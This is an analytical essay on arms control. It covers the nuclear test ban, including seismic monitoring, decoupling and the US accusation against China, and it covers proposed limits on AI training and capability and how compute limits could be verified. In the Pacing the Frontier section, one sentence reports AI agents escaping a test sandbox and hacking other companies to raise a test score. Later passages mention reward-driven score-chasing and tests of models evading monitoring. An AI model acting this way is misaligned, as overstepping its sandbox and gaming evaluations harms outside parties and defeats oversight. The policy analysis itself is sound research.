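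By November 2026, according to Kommersant, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including only 35 of the 44 on the list. Of the nine listed states that have not ratified it, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The conditions for entry into force have become harder to meet. In November an Iranian diplomat, quoted in Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*, said that American and Israeli attacks on his country's nuclear facilities could cause further delay.

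### The Senate's vote in 1999

President Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up for two years. When Democrats demanded action in the autumn of 1999, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered to hold a vote within days. He already had enough votes to defeat the treaty. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a few Republicans wouldn't allow one.

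On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it, and one voted "present". The treaty fell 19 votes short of the required two-thirds majority. Only four Republicans supported it.

Clinton had promised conditions to reassure doubters, including money for the weapons laboratories and a readiness to leave the treaty if an essential weapon could no longer be trusted. The theory of Kreps and colleagues suggests that a Democratic president needs a respected hawk to vouch for a treaty, and Clinton had not won one over. Dislike of Clinton, whom the Senate had tried and acquitted that February, probably also hurt the treaty's chances.

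Opponents argued that other countries could cheat with small or hidden tests, and that without tests the United States might lose confidence in its own ageing weapons. Both arguments were substantial, and twenty-seven years later there is much better evidence on them.

### What the monitoring network can hear

In 1999, work on the treaty's monitoring network had barely begun. By early 2026, 307 of its planned 337 stations and laboratories were operating, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna preparing to enforce the ban. Some stations measure vibrations in the ground. Others detect sound travelling through the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air. A fourth kind samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear, though a well-sealed underground test may release none.

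An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so it produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, masses of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. Analysts can normally tell the two apart if several stations record the event clearly.

The monitoring network was designed to detect an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. It can now detect one of 500 tonnes anywhere in the world, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. But the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant in November that it would never be able to register explosions with yields close to zero. The network can detect much smaller explosions near some old test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with records of past explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate that this comparison might reveal explosions of only a few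 tons. The network detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, which was smaller than 1,000 tonnes.

A country could try to hide a nuclear test by setting off the device in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device is packed tightly against rock, and the shock crushes the rock around it. In a chamber, the hot gas first spreads out, so it pushes on the walls less violently and produces weaker seismic waves. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2026), which maintains American warheads, compares the effect to the way a stealth aircraft looks small on radar.

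According to a 2012 National Academies of Sciences review cited by Liang, the best result on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller, and the reduction in hard rock like that at China's test site would be 20 to 40 times. A 300-ton explosion in hard rock might then look like one of 8 to 15 tons. But a country that cheats can't be sure beforehand how well the chamber will work, and must also hide the digging and keep radioactive gas from leaking.

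So the senators who said that nobody could verify a zero-yield ban were right, and still are. But this matters much less if the tests that escape detection are of little use. An earlier National Academies review, in 2002, concluded that a country could not confidently hide a test larger than one or two kilotons. According to the 2012 review, tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and somewhat larger ones could help improve or validate some designs. A country would have to take greater risks to develop a modern hydrogen bomb through secret tests.

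The simple game shows why weak monitoring may be enough here. When cheating raised the value of a year from 3 to 5, deterring it took an 11 per cent yearly chance of detection. If small secret tests raise the value to only 3.5, about 3 per cent is enough. This assumes that the other side responds to detected cheating by racing and never makes a false accusation.

The treaty also lets members ask a country suspected of testing for an explanation and then vote to send inspectors. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising inspections in Namibia when Floyd spoke to Kommersant, but they can't carry out a real one until the treaty enters into force. The Senate rejected the treaty partly because small tests were hard to detect, and its vote helped to keep the best means of investigating them unavailable.

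### Whether old weapons still work

The concern about reliability was reasonable in 1999. Only a few years earlier, the United States had begun stockpile stewardship, a programme to maintain its warheads without exploding them. The directors of the weapons laboratories told senators that they expected it to succeed but could not yet be certain.

Each year engineers take apart a sample of warheads and look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of age, and they replace worn parts. Scientists study plutonium in subcritical experiments and use powerful X-ray machines and lasers to reproduce some of the conditions inside an exploding weapon. They combine the results in supercomputer simulations, which they check against records of past tests.

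This has worked better than many critics expected. According to Rusten, the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that there is no technical or military need for explosive tests. Their certifications might be partly political, but the National Academies reached a similar conclusion in 2012, with the condition that the government keep funding the programme properly. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found in 2006 that the plutonium cores of most American warheads should last more than a century.

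The evidence is strongest for designs that the United States tested before 1992. Each replacement part changes a weapon slightly, and new designs would be harder to trust. The laboratories have dealt with this mainly by staying close to designs they know. An American government that wanted a very different weapon might again feel it needed to test.

### Russia withdraws its ratification

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Its officials said they were restoring parity with the United States, which had signed but never ratified. They said Russia would not test unless the United States did.

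The withdrawal changed little in law, because the treaty was not in force and Russia remained a signatory. A month later Russia completed its part of the monitoring network, and all 32 facilities on its territory still send data to Vienna. That data could expose a Russian test, so continuing to send it is some sign that Russia wants the ban to last, although seismic stations in other countries would probably detect a large test anyway.

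Still, the withdrawal was a warning. Russia had suspended New START nine months earlier and was at war in Ukraine, and some Russian commentators wanted a nuclear test to frighten Western governments. By putting itself in the same legal position as the United States, Russia made it clearer that it would refrain from testing only as long as the United States did.

### Who gains from a freeze on testing

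The nuclear powers stopped testing at very different stages:

| Country | Test explosions | Last announced test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |

The American and British totals both include 24 joint tests, and several simultaneous explosions usually count as one test.

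The United States has carried out about 23 times as many nuclear tests as China. Scientists still need data from these tests to check their simulations against real explosions. If testing resumed and each country carried out 20 more tests, the American total would grow by 2 per cent and the Chinese total by 44 per cent. China would probably learn much more from the extra tests, since it has tried fewer designs.

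Among people who care chiefly about American strength, the main argument against resuming nuclear tests is that it would erode the American lead. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. Rusten, a former American arms control official, thinks the United States and Russia have the most to lose from renewed testing. India and Pakistan could also improve weapons they have little experience with.

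Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, disagrees, arguing that war is less likely if a country tests its weapons and knows that they work. His argument has some merit, since a deterrent has to be believable. But the agency responsible for the weapons and the military command that would use them have both said they have no technical need to test.

China's restraint is harder to explain. The Soviet Union refused the 1964 freeze because it was behind, but China accepted a much greater disadvantage in 1996. One explanation is that China had just completed a series of tests and had some modern designs to build. The test ban was also easier to accept than a freeze on numbers would have been, because it left China free to build as many of these designs as it liked. China has since built several hundred warheads without an announced test.

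China also had to consider that resuming tests would give the United States and Russia a reason to test, at sites that both keep ready. Rusten thinks Beijing is very unlikely to test first. China may gain the most if everyone tests, but it would still have to accept much of the blame for starting.

The moratoria have therefore lasted because the leading states want to keep their advantage, China can expand without testing, and each state expects the others to respond if it tests. World opinion has also discouraged testing. Floyd (2026) calculates in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* that countries carried out about one test every nine days in the fifty years after 1945. Since the treaty opened for signature, there have been fewer than a dozen announced tests, all by the three states on the list that never signed it.

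### The charge against China

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, but no warheads. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned American tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to prepare options for testing in case the United States went ahead.

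The administration gave a different explanation on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said in Geneva that "an equal basis" referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests. In the speech, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

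Floyd replied the same day that his network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, according to the CTBTO. This was a weak rebuttal, because the network can't reliably identify explosions below 500 tonnes. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the threshold, and he said the data alone could not establish their cause. Their estimated locations were about 60 kilometres apart.

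American officials have released a few details of their case. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, China's old test site, and that the signals looked like a single explosion rather than mining or an earthquake. Kimball reports that officials put its size at about 10 tons. If 10 tons was only the apparent size, and a chamber in hard rock had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, its true size would have been 200 to 400 tons. That would fit DiNanno's charge, but the estimate assumes the decoupling that he needs to prove.

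Independent evidence is inconclusive. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute quoted by Liang, also found a small signal from the region but could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The signal had the strong compressional waves of an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look similar when only one station records it well. Rusten notes that the two events reported by the CTBTO were more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site, although signals this faint are hard to locate.

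China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. It did not explain the seismic events (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). Yeaw also said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site, according to the Star Tribune. That refusal is suspicious, but a government might also refuse in order to protect secrets about legal activity at the site.

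The public evidence leaves open the possibility of a small explosion, but nothing shows that it was nuclear. The American government may have better intelligence that it won't publish. There is even less public evidence for the older charge against Russia. Since 2019 American officials have said that Russia has probably carried out tiny supercritical tests, which Moscow denies. The network would have detected only larger tests, although Kommersant suggested in September that it would have caught any Russian or Chinese ones.

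### American preparations

The United States still hasn't made clear whether it intends to set off a nuclear explosion. According to Kimball, an internal NNSA document from February calls for carrying out the president's testing order before the end of 2028 but doesn't settle what kind of test that means. In the autumn of 2025, the United States was the only country to vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty.

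On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off a large charge of conventional explosive in a chamber under the Nevada test site, about 300 metres down, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Instruments recorded vibrations, low-pitched sound, electromagnetic signals and the spread of tracer gases. The NNSA wanted to learn what signals a decoupled explosion produces so that American sensors could recognise one elsewhere.

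The experiment broke no rule, since it involved no nuclear reaction. Better detection should make a test ban easier to keep, but it could also help Washington justify leaving the moratorium. Kommersant points out that if American sensors detected something suspicious, the United States could claim that others had resumed testing first. Nobody could send inspectors to check that claim.

### What would end the restraint

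Tests by smaller powers probably would not end the halt in testing by the five older nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the five openly resumed testing. The smaller powers' tests posed no immediate threat to the balance between the larger arsenals.

An openly announced American test would be much more dangerous. Putin has promised to match one, and his government has told the military and the state nuclear company to prepare the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. In November a Russian envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated that Russia would respond in proportion and said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. China has not publicly threatened to do the same, but it would have the most to learn from testing once the others had made it acceptable again.

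American law would not stop the president from resuming nuclear tests. The 1992 moratorium law banned tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and India did so in 1998. Congress could still refuse to fund a test. The NNSA has estimated in the past that a fully instrumented test would take two to three years to prepare, which would give opponents time to object and Russia and China time to prepare their own tests.

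A false accusation could do as much damage as a real violation. If Washington believes that China is testing, it will value its own restraint less, even if the seismic event in 2020 was only a small earthquake. If China did test, an American test would not undo what China learned, and it would free China to carry out tests too large to hide.

Governments could narrow the dispute without waiting for all nine missing ratifications. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. Splitting atoms release neutrons, so detectors that count neutrons could show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself. The visitors might need to learn little else about the weapon. Such visits would make future accusations easier to check, though they could not settle what happened at Lop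 Nur in 2020.

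## Limits on AI that have been proposed, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

A nuclear test ban stops weapons development at a step that other countries can often detect. Some AI proposals would limit a comparable step, training, in which a developer runs an enormous amount of data through a model to give it its abilities. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips. Other proposals would limit how capable the finished models are, or how armed forces may use them. The United States and China have adopted none of the proposed limits on training or capability. They have agreed only on a way to handle AI incidents and on loosely worded rules about military use.

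### A treaty to halt progress

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation, thinks that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards it, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of a council running the treaty and would try to bring in nearly every other country.

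The treaty would count the total operations in a training run:

| Operations in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |

The upper threshold is low by today's standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. People could go on using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on the same scale, so the treaty would freeze what AI can do.

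A ceiling on operations would not limit AI's abilities for long, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. The 1972 ceilings on launchers had a similar gap, since they left room for more warheads. The treaty would therefore also ban research towards more capable general models, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research.

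The proposed treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. A small hidden cluster could quickly train a model that should have been monitored, but would need years to train one that the treaty bans.

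Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If anyone still worked towards superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means. Sanctions would be a weak threat against the United States or China, so the main penalty between them would be a return to the race, as in the simple game. Because both would keep their chips, a cheat and its rival could both move fast. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips, which might lengthen the time a breakout would take to a decade or more, but they wanted to preserve the safe uses of AI.

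This would be an extremely deep agreement by the standard of Downs and colleagues, because both countries are heading far beyond its limits. It would also require the United States to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the political will does not yet exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

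### Pacing the frontier

Many employees of AI companies want a slowdown, or at least the means to arrange one. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signers, 1,324 by the count in Willison (2026), included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

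The letter asked for tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The proposal would not yet bind anyone or set a numerical limit. Its central request doesn't name China, although an international effort without China would not address the main rivalry. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends starting early because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate may be unable to, or may have to use much worse methods.

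In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expects to be considerably harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step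 Plan*.

Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supported restricting China's access to advanced chips, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him, but neither government was receptive. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. The plan resembled the freeze that Moscow refused in 1964, because American companies would slow down while they were ahead, and their government was making it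 harder for China to catch up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successor. Companies could not pass certain levels of capability unless their safeguards had also improved.

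How much the waiting period slows development depends on how quickly one model follows another. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days and needs each one to build the next. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 270 days, so the company would produce fewer than three new models in two years instead of four. If it could make useful progress during the wait, the effect would be smaller. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

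These rules would bind companies under American law. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. He argues that tighter controls would help the United States stay ahead, giving its companies room to be careful. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him rejecting a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

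Part 2 therefore proposes a national slowdown protected by export controls, without an agreement with China. If the American lead shrank, a 90-day wait would be harder to defend in Washington. Trump already argues for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up.

Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei assumes, without really arguing for it, that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Amodei's main disagreement with Scher and colleagues is over this assumption. An extra year or two could be very valuable if developers already know roughly how to make AI safe, but it may only postpone the disaster if nobody knows how to control superintelligence.

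### A limit on capability, and how to measure it

Hours after Amodei published Part 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it had exactly the goals its makers intended. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

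This amounts to a series of temporary freezes, each lasting until safety work reaches an agreed milestone. It would bind only the companies that accepted it, so a Chinese company would not be covered unless it joined. The essay doesn't mention China. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also give governments no specific role.

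The suggested yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Pachocki had made the case for it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually follow in a text of N tokens had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the model's log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

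L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N.

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower scores mean better predictions.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
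| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Not yet known |

The percentages are geometric averages and assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. Large changes in ability came with these seemingly small improvements, and Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better.

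Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a basis for limits, because it falls when researchers find a more efficient way to train a model to predict text, even if the number of operations stays the same. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for such things as solving problems and writing working code. This can make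 a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports it, illustrates the point. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

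A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also score about the same, though they were released almost three years apart. On this evidence, a loss limit set in 2023 could have missed most of OpenAI's progress over the next two years.

Kaplan also warned that developers could easily game the measure once it became a target. For instance, a company might make its model slightly worse at the kind of text in the test while leaving it just as useful elsewhere. A limit on pretraining alone could also make models less safe, because it would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

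Pachocki had already admitted that companies test their models on different texts, and OpenAI's main test uses internal code that outsiders can't see. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also doubted whether different companies' scores were comparable. Pachocki had also admitted that loss doesn't capture later training, but he argues that surprising new abilities originate in pretraining and that later training mostly draws them out. He may be right, but an agreement has to cover the abilities people can use.

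Kaplan would combine tests of finished models (including whether they can evade monitoring) with evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research and with auditors based inside the companies. He would also delay the internal use of a new model to build its successor. This mixture would be harder to game than a limit based on one number, but also harder to negotiate, since rivals would have to agree on many tests and on who judges the results.

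The proposed cap on total operations would cover reinforcement learning, but developers could still improve their models with better algorithms. The proposed limit on loss would account for better pretraining algorithms but not for reinforcement learning. Under either limit, developers would probably shift their efforts to whatever it left out, as navies did by building cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

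### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing have not agreed to limits like these. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement about one use of AI, and it didn't restrict AI in early-warning systems or military planning, which might influence the person making the decision. Both governments probably gave up little by making it, since neither was likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

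Trump and Xi took a more practical step in September 2026, at the end of a three-day summit in Washington. Their governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an AI agent from one country attacked hospitals in the other, for example, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel could improve crisis stability, but it does not limit what either side may build.

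Trump and Xi reached the most recent understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rule would govern how both armed forces use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

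The wording counts an officer as involved whether they spend an hour examining one target or approve a list of 500 in a minute. It also leaves unclear whether a large cyberattack is a major military operation. The governments have announced no means of checking compliance, and foreign satellites can't detect whether a person or a program gave an order. Even so, if both sides expect people to make these decisions, each might be less likely to automate them out of fear that the other already has.

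In the same week, on 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese account of the summit nevertheless included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and the competition, and said American companies needed to keep their technological lead.

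He has a point, because rivals can agree on how to avoid an accidental war while still competing. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, during a missile race. But the chip controls, unlike the understandings, affect what China can build. For now, Washington is trying to limit Chinese AI without China's consent.

### Whether nuclear history is a good guide

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and critics doubt that the comparison works. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics she cites object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They also say that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that the technology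 is changing quickly and unpredictably.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing a rivalry and can show governments which approaches are likely to fail. It is also useful to know if a nuclear policy worked for reasons that don't hold for AI. Although the Baruch Plan failed, the years after 1945 also show that governments may briefly take radical ideas seriously when a new technology alarms them.

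The critics are most persuasive against proposals to copy a nuclear institution directly, because inspectors have no obvious way to account for algorithms as they do for uranium. The critics' objections matter less to the question of what makes rivals keep a bargain. In the simple game, that depends on gains, losses and the chance of detection, whatever the weapon. The differences between the technologies affect those values. Because AI is so useful to civilians, for example, a strict freeze would deprive both countries of medical and economic benefits that a missile freeze never threatened. This makes the freeze less valuable, so deterring cheating requires better monitoring.

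In a study included in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan's failure that any AI proposal that locks in one country's advantage will look unfair to its rivals. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the leading AI powers will reach a broad agreement until those powers have a similar shared understanding of stability.

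Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz also discusses, suggest Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power would hold back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. But sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, might only delay the work, and a government that expected to finish first might accept the risk. The threat could also make a crisis more dangerous if each side believed it had to attack before the other's AI became too strong to stop.

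## Whether a limit on AI could be checked

The United States and China could keep a limit on AI for long only if each could catch the other breaking it in time to respond. To check a limit on training, a government would need to know what its rival's declared computers were doing and whether the rival had others it hadn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a country that cheats will do so wherever its rival's checks are weaker. Even perfect monitoring of known data centres would therefore do little to prevent cheating if a country could easily hide another one.

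### Why most proposals count chips

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy them onto ordinary storage drives, and the programs that produced them take up even less space, so satellites can't find either. The thousands of chips used in training are much harder to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for limiting the computing power, or compute, used in training: outsiders can detect large amounts of it, governments can control who buys the chips, and inspectors can measure it by the number of operations.

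Only a few companies can make leading AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, and that this will probably stay true for some years. A country that wanted a hidden data centre would therefore have to divert chips from known factories or use chips it already had.

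### Finding the chips

To track new chips, governments would give each one an identity number at the factory and record its owner and location in a registry. Inspectors would then check random samples. If a company had secretly moved 100 of its 1,000 registered chips, an inspector who asked to see 30 chosen at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests asking owners to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice.

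Inspectors would need to make sure that the machines worked, not just read their serial numbers. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment describes dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, which stood in for the real ones during an inspection.

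Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could also show roughly where the chip is. The server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. Avellar and Grunewald think such a system could be working in about a year. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, allowed two to four years. Scher and Thiergart were worried about governments, which might extract the secret key and let another machine answer, while Avellar and Grunewald were mainly concerned with smugglers.

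A country can search satellite images for data centres that its rival has not declared, but small ones are hard to spot. A site with 10,000 H100s, the chip analysts usually use as a unit of computing power, draws about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or supermarket. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. That is one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records could help, because data centres draw a steady load day and night, but the rival's power companies would have to share the records.

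Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no AI chips. A developer may also be able to spread one training run across several sites, but it would still need the chips.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Of the possible methods, on-site inspection could start soonest. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone removed or rewired the chips. They might also see secrets. Theft is a greater danger than it was when Americans inspected a Soviet missile plant, because a stolen copy of a model's weights would give a rival the model itself. Most of the other methods are designed to avoid this problem by revealing less to inspectors, as the INF Treaty did when it kept them outside the factory gate.

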